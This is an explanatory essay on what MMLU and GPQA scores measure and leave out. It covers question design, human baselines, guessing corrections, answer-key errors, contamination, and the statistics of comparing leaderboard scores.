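# What GPQA and MMLU scores leave out, and the evaluations that test other abilities

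## What GPQA and MMLU are, and the argument against relying on them

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) are multiple-choice tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. MMLU, published in 2020, covers 57 school, university and professional subjects. GPQA, published in 2023, covers graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Developers quote scores on such tests when they release a model, and people have come to use the scores as a quick measure of how capable a model is. Critics argue that this misleads people who have to choose between models.

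### How a benchmark works

People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU and GPQA have both been headline benchmarks, meaning that people widely quote a single score on them to sum up a model.

The simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question and 10% on a test with ten. On a four-option test, a model that knew the answers to 20% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 40% on average.

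Some models score below chance, which is 25% on four-option GPQA questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, measured an average of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs. The score was below chance because of formatting, since Epoch's grading program gives no points when it can't find an answer in the prescribed form.

Testers also choose how to prompt the model. A few-shot prompt includes a handful of example questions with answers before the test question, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester instructs the model to write out its reasoning before it picks an option.

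A short program can grade multiple-choice answers but not business memos, so for work like memos testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses LLM judges in AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judges either check a submission against one pass-or-fail criterion or pick the better of two submissions. The firm uses a panel of three models from different developers for each verdict, because a judge may favour output from its own model family.

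AA-Briefcase consists of agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or business software. The model receives source files (chat exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts), works for up to 500 turns on a sealed computer without internet access, and submits finished documents. AutomationBench-AA, another agentic test run by Artificial Analysis, needs no judge. The model operates simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce, and a program then checks whether the right records have changed. The testers keep its 657 tasks private, as a held-out test set, so that developers cannot train on them. The questions in MMLU and GPQA are public, so copies can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

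### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Models had reached human-level scores on two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU as a harder test, covering material that people have to study. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. The questions are multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric.

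The questions vary widely in difficulty. One high-school mathematics question gives exchange rates between invented units (4 daps make 7 yaps, 5 yaps make 3 baps) and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The answer is 40, which takes two multiplications to find. A law question describes a salesman who ignores a no-trespassing sign and is hurt by a buried explosive charge, and asks whether he can recover damages and on what ground. A medicine question gives blood results after thyroid surgery and asks which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

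Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as its answer, instead of having it write one out. By this method, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions stayed near 25%. The largest version's scores varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry.

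Workers the team hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% without having a group of experts take the test. It used the accuracy of human test-takers at the 95th percentile on the underlying exams (around 87% for the medical licensing exam) and made an educated guess where it had no such number.

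GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and top scores hardly changed for more than a year. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted that most leading models of early and mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%, so they made a harder version. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 fields and added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two existing collections of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo then wrote extra wrong options to bring each question from four options to ten. Human experts removed faulty questions and any "wrong" options that were actually correct, so only 83% of the 12,032 questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

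MMLU-Pro requires more calculation than the original MMLU. An engineering question may require the model to derive a formula and work through several steps of arithmetic before it considers the options. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher when Wang and colleagues let it write out its reasoning than when it answered directly, whereas most models had done better on the original MMLU without writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues also sorted 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors.

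When MMLU-Pro was released, it separated models that had scored almost the same on MMLU. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4-Turbo 63.7%, a gap of about nine points, compared with one point on MMLU. By early 2026, the top scores on MMLU-Pro were close together too. The fifteen best models all scored 87% or above, with Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. On the original MMLU, OpenAI's o1-preview had already reached 92.3% in September 2024, above the estimated score for experts.

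### GPQA and its Diamond subset

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in late 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that an intelligent outsider with a search engine would still fail. Other specialists in the same field and skilled people from other fields then answered each question as validators.

A sample question on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and four possible differences in energy between them: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The model has to choose the difference that would let an observer tell the two levels apart. A solver needs to recall that the energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by its lifetime. That is about 7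 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other, so only 10⁻⁴ is larger than the uncertainty. The arithmetic is easy, and the constant takes seconds to look up. The hard part for someone outside the field is recognizing that the uncertainty principle applies.

Most of the GPQA scores that developers now quote come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the subset contains questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Three non-experts tried each question, so at most one of them was right.

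### Which human score belongs to which test

The two most familiar human scores, 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, are for the wider GPQA set. The non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and had free use of the web. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the expert score rises to 74% after discounting errors that the experts themselves identified. Rein gave a similar range, 65% to 75%, in a March 2024 post that DailyAI reproduced, and added that the experts had internet access too.

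People often apply these numbers to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, for instance, says experts reach 65% on Diamond's 198 questions and non-experts 34%. That cannot be right, because Rein's team chose those questions based on the validators' own answers, which raised the experts' score on the subset and lowered the non-experts'. Taken literally, the selection rule would give the expert validators 100%. Stanford HAI reports 81.2% for them, so the team probably applied the rule less strictly than the short descriptions of it suggest.

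A separate group of experts offers a cleaner comparison because they had no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI recruited these experts, who had PhDs, to answer Diamond questions for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the o1 model. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. This score, too, seems to have been misattributed. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* test code lists an expert baseline of 69.7% and credits it to the original GPQA paper.

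Whether OpenAI's o1 outperformed human experts on GPQA Diamond depends on which experts it is compared with. In September 2024 it scored 77.3%, above the recruited PhDs but below the validators' 81.2%. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

### From 39% to 96%

| When | Model | Score | Questions | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | GPQA | Rein and colleagues |
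| March 2024 | Claude 3 | just under 60% | GPQA | Anthropic |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | Diamond | OpenAI |
| Late 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | Diamond | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | best model of the year | 93% | Diamond | Stanford HAI |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Diamond | Vals AI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Diamond | Artificial Analysis |

The best models went from well below the experts to above them in roughly a year. A model that scores 96.3% misses about seven of the 198 questions. The upward trend is clear, but the rows come from different testers using different settings, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs and Vals AI lists 59%. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not trace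 it further because testers often do not publish their prompts.

### The argument in six premises

The argument against relying on these scores is mostly scattered across surveys of the field and notes from firms that run the tests. The combined argument has six premises.

1. People choose models by headline scores. A company that buys access to a model, or a programmer who builds a product on one, compares a few numbers from release announcements and leaderboards and favours the higher. Developers do publish their own GPQA Diamond scores in release papers and blog posts, and Epoch AI picked Diamond as one of its first two benchmarks partly because researchers and practitioners used it so often.

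2. Those scores measure something narrow. MMLU and GPQA consist of short text questions on academic subjects, each with one correct option. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes this as a familiar recipe: text only, easy to grade, and within the reach of a human expert in a matter of hours. Much paid work fits none of that.

3. Among the models that people choose between, the differences carry little information. Buyers mostly compare frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, and these sit close together. In early 2026 just over four points separated the first model on MMLU-Pro from the fifteenth, by Stanford HAI's count. Vals AI no longer runs Diamond on new models, on the ground that it has saturated: the best scores are so near the ceiling that the test has stopped separating the models.

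4. Other abilities do not follow from them. A model that answers graduate physics questions may still lose a clause in a long contract, ignore a word limit, or make up a fact instead of admitting that it does not know. Clock-reading supplies a vivid case. GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of Diamond questions correctly in Vals AI's tests, yet Stanford HAI reports that it read analog clocks correctly only about half the time, where people manage about 90%.

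5. Those abilities matter for usefulness, that is, for how well a model does the work its user wants done, judged by that work's own standards. An assistant that summarises case files has to find what is in the files, keep to the format its user set and leave out what it cannot support. On this view a wrong answer in any of these respects costs the user more than a missed chemistry question.

6. Better tests of them exist. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one ingredient of the old recipe, for instance by setting longer tasks or accepting output that is hard to grade, and concedes that such benchmarks take more time and money to build. Artificial Analysis already computes its main index from nine tests, none of which is MMLU-Pro or GPQA.

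The conclusion is that someone choosing a model should give MMLU and GPQA scores little weight and look instead at tests of the abilities the work requires. The first three premises support only giving the scores little weight. A buyer could accept that a two-point lead on GPQA Diamond is meaningless and still have no better way to compare models. The advice to use other tests also depends on the claims that other abilities vary independently, that they matter to the user, and that someone can measure them well.

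A reader could also accept the third premise and reject the fourth. GPQA scores might correlate with results on nearly everything else across all models from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, yet predict almost nothing about those results among the ten best models of a given month.

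## What a multiple-choice score measures

The claim that MMLU and GPQA measure something narrow concerns their construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The test is valid to the extent that better reasoning, rather than something else, produces more matches.

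Reliability is a separate property, meaning that repeating a test gives nearly the same result. Multiple-choice tests tend to be reliable because grading them requires no judgement. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) agree that these tests reliably measure multiple-choice performance. But they argue that the tests have poor construct validity as measures of how well models produce answers, which is what people mostly use models for.

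A difficult test doesn't necessarily measure the ability it is meant to measure. Experts would score lower on a quiz about telephone numbers from a 1950s directory than on GPQA, but a high score on that quiz wouldn't be evidence of scientific reasoning.

### Guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With a chance level of c, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

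k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so a score of 90% corresponds to (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 87% known. The 40% score in the earlier example corresponds to 20% known. The correction is large for weak models and small for strong ones. It never changes the order of models on a single test, but it matters when comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 70% corresponds to 60% known on MMLU and about 67% known on a test with ten options.

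The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, so it can overstate what a model with partial knowledge knows. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, but had to guess between the other two, would score about 50%. The formula would convert that to 33%, although the model did not know the answer to any question. Firm misconceptions cause the opposite error, because a model does worse than chance on the questions they affect. Neither MMLU nor GPQA deducts marks for wrong answers, so a model always gains by guessing, which matters in tests of hallucination.

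### Answering without the question

A reader can sometimes identify the correct option without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model did better than always picking the most common answer, by up to 33 points. The team found no evidence that memorised questions alone explained this. The models could sometimes infer a plausible question from the options, and occasionally the original one.

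Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct options without seeing the questions, then tested it on new options. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. They suspect that options written by language models, like many of those in MMLU-Pro, make the correct option easier to pick without the question. In one biology question, the correct option lists six cell components and each of the other nine lists three. In a question about entropy, nine options have the unit J/K and the correct one is 0, with no unit.

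These experiments show that shortcuts exist, but not that models rely on them when they can read the question. Without special training, the same Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 commonsense questions to detect models that rely on shortcuts in the options. None of the 12 models they tested did so when they could read the question. Such shortcuts probably account for little of a strong model's score.

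Options also let a model check its work. Chandak and colleagues observed that models usually solve the problem first, and if their result is not on the list, they try again or go through the options one at a time. On the entropy question, Google's Gemma 3 calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose the nearest, 3.2. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question supplies no options, so the model gets no such warning of an error.

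Chandak and colleagues removed this help with a procedure they call answer matching. The tested model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as the correct option, which is much easier than judging it without a key. Two people graded about 800 free-form answers on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and the better matching models agreed with them about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

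The team also ran the comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check free answers. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method agreed with the program's checks. Scott's π has the same form as the guessing correction, with the rate of agreement in place of the score, and it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer.

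When models had to answer without the options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model in the comparison got 60%. Some rankings also changed, with small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and some open models that had done well on multiple choice moving down. The figures cover only part of each test, since many questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"). The graders kept 126 of the 198 Diamond questions and dropped much of the law, history and psychology from their MMLU-Pro sample.

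The gap seems to shrink as models improve. On questions about the news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports a gap of 21 points for GPT-4o mini and still 11 points for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

### Option order and prompt wording

A score should not depend on whether the right answer is option B or option D. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 open models on MMLU before and after changes that leave the questions intact. They shuffled the options, put the correct one in the same position every time, and replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols. They also switched from the usual method, which compares the probabilities of the letters, to the "cloze" method, which shows the model one option at a time and compares the probabilities of the options' full text.

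Changes like these moved models by up to eight places in the ranking. Two of them dropped Yi-6B from third to seventh or eighth, while Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never moved by more than two places. Shuffling the options in three subjects left the two strongest models in first and second place.

The text around the question also affects the score. *State of What Art?* (2024) reports that rewording an instruction changed models' scores and rankings on two other collections of tasks. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a few-shot prompt. The MMLU scores of four open models varied by 16 to 29 points as a result, and Llama 3.1 70B's score ranged from 64% to 80%.

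Hanna and Feng (2026) tested newer models in *A, B, C, or Stable?* by rotating the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama 3.1 8B on 55%. The guessing correction predicts similar rates. The models' scores of 82%, 84% and 59% imply that they did not know 24%, 21% and 55% of the answers, and a blind guess would rarely land on the same option in all four arrangements. The match is rough, because some answers that stayed the same were wrong, but it suggests that reordering mostly changes answers the model was unsure of. A frontier model that knows nearly all of MMLU should have few such answers, although Hanna and Feng tested only small models.

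### Errors in the answer key

Some MMLU questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. The experts checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. The team estimates from this sample that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

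The errors are spread very unevenly across subjects. In Virology, the worst subject, 57% of the checked questions were faulty, most often because the answer key was wrong. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In a logic question, one formula is marked correct and an equivalent formula with different brackets is marked incorrect. Many law questions depend on US law but don't mention it.

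Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on Virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions in the sample. The original scores made these models look poor at virology because the answer key was faulty. Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, but these are hard to interpret because the "before" ranks come from a public leaderboard with dozens of models and the "after" ranks from a group of ten.

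Faulty questions also limit the score a perfect model can get on both GPQA and MMLU. They matter most for top-scoring models, whose few remaining "mistakes" may not be their own. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, in which experts traced the errors reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the benchmark, the grader or the model. It concludes that leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated once the scores are corrected.

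In Professional Law and Formal Logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that works out its answers should not reproduce errors in the answer key. The team sees this as possible evidence that the models had memorised the questions along with the key.

### Contamination

The direct way to look for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 by looking for runs of words that appeared in both. The method requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private, and it misses reworded copies. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), training on rephrased MMLU questions raised a model to GPT-4's score.

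Reworded copies of test questions are also common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming test. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these copies.

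People without access to a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. If the provider reveals the probability of each word, unusually high values suggest that it was. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's output. They ask the model for the next word of a passage, once with the passage alone and once with similar passages placed before it. Similar passages usually help with unfamiliar text but tend to interfere with text the model has memorised. On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored 0.95 at distinguishing datasets used in training from those that were not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team calls its results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

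Another behavioural test is to hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to restore it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tried this with 513 MMLU questions, and six models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time on average. That is hard to explain without some memorisation, although a few options, such as the next number in a series, are guessable. The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence of memorisation because it also counts questions where the model could fill in a single missing word, which can often be guessed from the rest of the sentence.

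None of these methods measures how many points contamination adds. To estimate this, researchers compare scores on the original questions with scores on rewritten or new ones. Reddy M and Karmakar found that paraphrasing 100 MMLU questions lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, although GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9 points. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, so something probably went wrong in the testing.

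Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF*, a larger replacement test, by collecting new questions from more than 1,000 websites, rewording them and keeping half private. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the private half. Contamination doesn't explain the whole gap, because the team also deliberately chose harder questions and often replaced an option with "None of the other choices". OpenAI's other models lost 13 to 16 points and stayed in the same order. Llama 3.3 70B lost more than Qwen2.5 72B and fell behind it.

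In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) used the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from MMLU and three other tests, each in its original wording and in a paraphrase. They ranked the models twice, using a statistical model that separates ability from question difficulty. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

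Xiao and Cheng also checked that their method could detect contamination. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions gained about 19 points on the original wording, and one dropped 17 places on GSM8K when scored on paraphrases. Among the public models, any contamination had apparently raised every model's score by a similar amount, but those models date from about 2023 and 2024.

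No comparable measurement seems to exist for MMLU or GPQA and the frontier models of 2026. Experiments on smaller models show what exposure can do:

- Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on data with reworded test questions mixed in at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000. Scores on a reasoning test called MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points, even on questions that had no copies in the data.
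- *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 10.8 points on six benchmarks after a small model trained on three copies of each test. On GPQA Diamond it beat a version of the model trained on 1.2 million clean examples.
- In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), larger models benefited more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

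Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions in training. On a tax-law dataset, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates contamination at roughly 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for the older GPT-4.1. Contamination could therefore raise a recent model's GPQA score by ten points, but nobody appears to have shown that this has happened. Inflation that all models share doesn't change their ranking, but a model could rank too high if its developer filtered its training data less well than others did.

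### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

Bean and colleagues examined how far benchmark developers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

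Most of the articles (78.2%) define what their benchmark is supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offer any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

The review covers what authors report, and an article may skip the argument for a test that works well, so the review doesn't show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. The reviewers' judgements also varied. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review is limited to conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies release on their own.

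### Exams made for people

About 38% of the benchmarks in the review drew on human exams or other existing material, as MMLU does. Such exams are attractive because they already have a record of sorting people well. A medical licensing exam works partly because someone who can name the vessel a surgeon damaged has usually also examined patients and written up their notes. These abilities develop together in people, but a language model may have one without the others. The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues point out that exams taken without a calculator use convenient numbers, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

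*Position* (2025) argues that a test calibrated on people loses its meaning when a model takes it. The model does not belong to the population the test was designed for, and the trait being tested may not exist in the model in the same form. The test would need measurement invariance, meaning that the relation between the hidden trait and the answers is the same for people and models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) and *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) raise this problem for personality questionnaires. A model will always produce some answer to an item about shyness, whether or not it has anything like that trait.

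The objection is weaker against a test of knowledge. The damaged vessel is the same whoever names it, so the score still measures the share of such questions that the model gets right. A person's high score suggests that they have a doctor's other abilities too, but that inference doesn't automatically hold for a model.

Defenders of the tests can reply that a score may predict a model's performance even if it doesn't work the way it does for people. If models with higher GPQA scores also do better at other things, the score is useful to a buyer, whatever the reason. *The Metanym Game* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. It compares GPQA Diamond scores with results on a test that uses freshly generated items, which no model can have memorised, and finds a correlation of 0.982. However, the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a strong correlation is easier to get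 across a wide range of ability. The paper also notes that contamination could have strengthened the correlation if more capable models had seen more of GPQA.

Anyone who gives this reply can no longer cite the exam's record of predicting people's other abilities as a reason to trust a model's score. The evidence on whether high-scoring models also have other abilities has to come from how models have performed on other tests and at work.

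## When a difference between two scores means something

A benchmark can accurately measure what models can do without being useful for ranking them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when statistical tests cannot separate the best models and those models are also close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the best models have similar scores but are well below that score, the paper calls this stagnation, and a stronger model may still pull ahead.

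A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level. The best model outscored the expert validators on GPQA Diamond in late 2024, and the top score rose another five points over the following year.

If a test is valid and saturated, meaning every leading model gets nearly everything right, then those models can do the task it tests. Unless the questions were in its training data, GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that it can answer hard multiple-choice science questions. The score doesn't show that AI has solved biology, physics or chemistry, and it doesn't help a buyer choose between GPT-6 Astra and models that score 95%.

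### Two questions out of 198

In Artificial Analysis' results, GPT-6 Astra leads GPQA Diamond with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%. The test has 198 questions, so that gap is about two questions.

Any such score depends partly on luck, because a different 198 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this effect. For a score s on n questions, it is

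SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

For GPT-6 Astra this gives √(0.963 × 0.037 / 198), or 1.34 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which is about 2.6 points. Gemini's standard error is 1.50 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.34² + 1.50²) = 2.0 points

A lead would therefore have to be about four points, or eight questions, to be significant at the usual 5% level. For a one-point lead to be significant at that level, the test would need roughly 3,100 questions.

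### Repeated runs

A model can also give different answers when it sees the same question twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. If a tester runs all n questions k times and averages the results, the two combine as

SE² = (data variance + prediction variance / k) / n

Running a test more times reduces only the prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both always give the same answers. Repeating the test would reproduce the two-question gap. But a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse it, because each score has a standard error of about five questions.

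Artificial Analysis seems to have averaged several runs already, because 96.3% of 198 questions is not a whole number. Averaging reduces the standard error only slightly on GPQA Diamond. For Grok 4, which scored 87%, the formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Epoch AI, which runs most models 16 times on this test, reports 2.0.

### Comparing answers question by question

A paired comparison takes the difference between two models' results on each question of the same test. Both models face the same easy and hard questions, so much of the luck cancels out. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong are evidence of which is better.

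Rounded to whole questions, GPT-6 Astra missed seven and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed nine. If they missed entirely different questions, they disagreed on 16, and the standard error of the difference is still 2.0 points. If Gemini missed the same seven and two more, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. Even then the lead isn't significant, because two disagreements that both favor GPT-6 Astra are like two coin tosses that both came up heads. With one answer per question, a significant lead would take at least six questions, or three points, even if every disagreement went the same way. The first fifteen models on Vals AI's leaderboard are all within three points of each other.

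Pairing works best together with repeated runs. According to Wang, two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, need to differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing or averaging repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. A tester with enough runs might therefore be able to confirm a small lead on GPQA Diamond, but someone who sees only the total scores on a leaderboard can't do the calculation.

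Leaderboards also involve many comparisons. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs on average would differ significantly at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, analysed six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims about rank need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons.

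### Test settings and developers' own scores

Sampling error is much smaller on the full MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Two models near 90% need to differ by only about 0.8 points for the gap to exceed sampling error, even without pairing. The four-point gap between the first and fifteenth models in early 2026 was probably not due to the choice of questions, but differences in how testers run the models can also produce gaps of that size.

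Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that the average score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch varied the prompt and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). That range could be chance, since the test has only 198 questions and repeating it with identical settings produced similar variation.

The company that hosts an open model had a clearer effect. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch counted as wrong answers in this experiment. One host didn't receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. More runs would not correct these faults, and a customer of the same host may also get truncated answers.

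Developers choose their own settings and have an interest in high scores. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
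| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error. No result was larger than 1, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance. Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

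The comparison rules out large exaggeration, but it could not have detected a gap smaller than about four to six points. Epoch's standard errors are also larger than this comparison needs, because they include luck in the choice of questions, which should mostly cancel when both scores for a model come from the same 198 questions. Developers reported seven of the published scores themselves, while Mistral's came from a third party. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Slight inflation or better-chosen settings could explain that, but so could chance, since a fair coin gives at least six heads in seven tosses about 6% of the time.

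Some gaps are larger. Anthropic's and Epoch's scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by ten points, which is more than three standard errors. The comparison left out that model because Anthropic had a stronger one.

### Invalid questions and the practical ceiling

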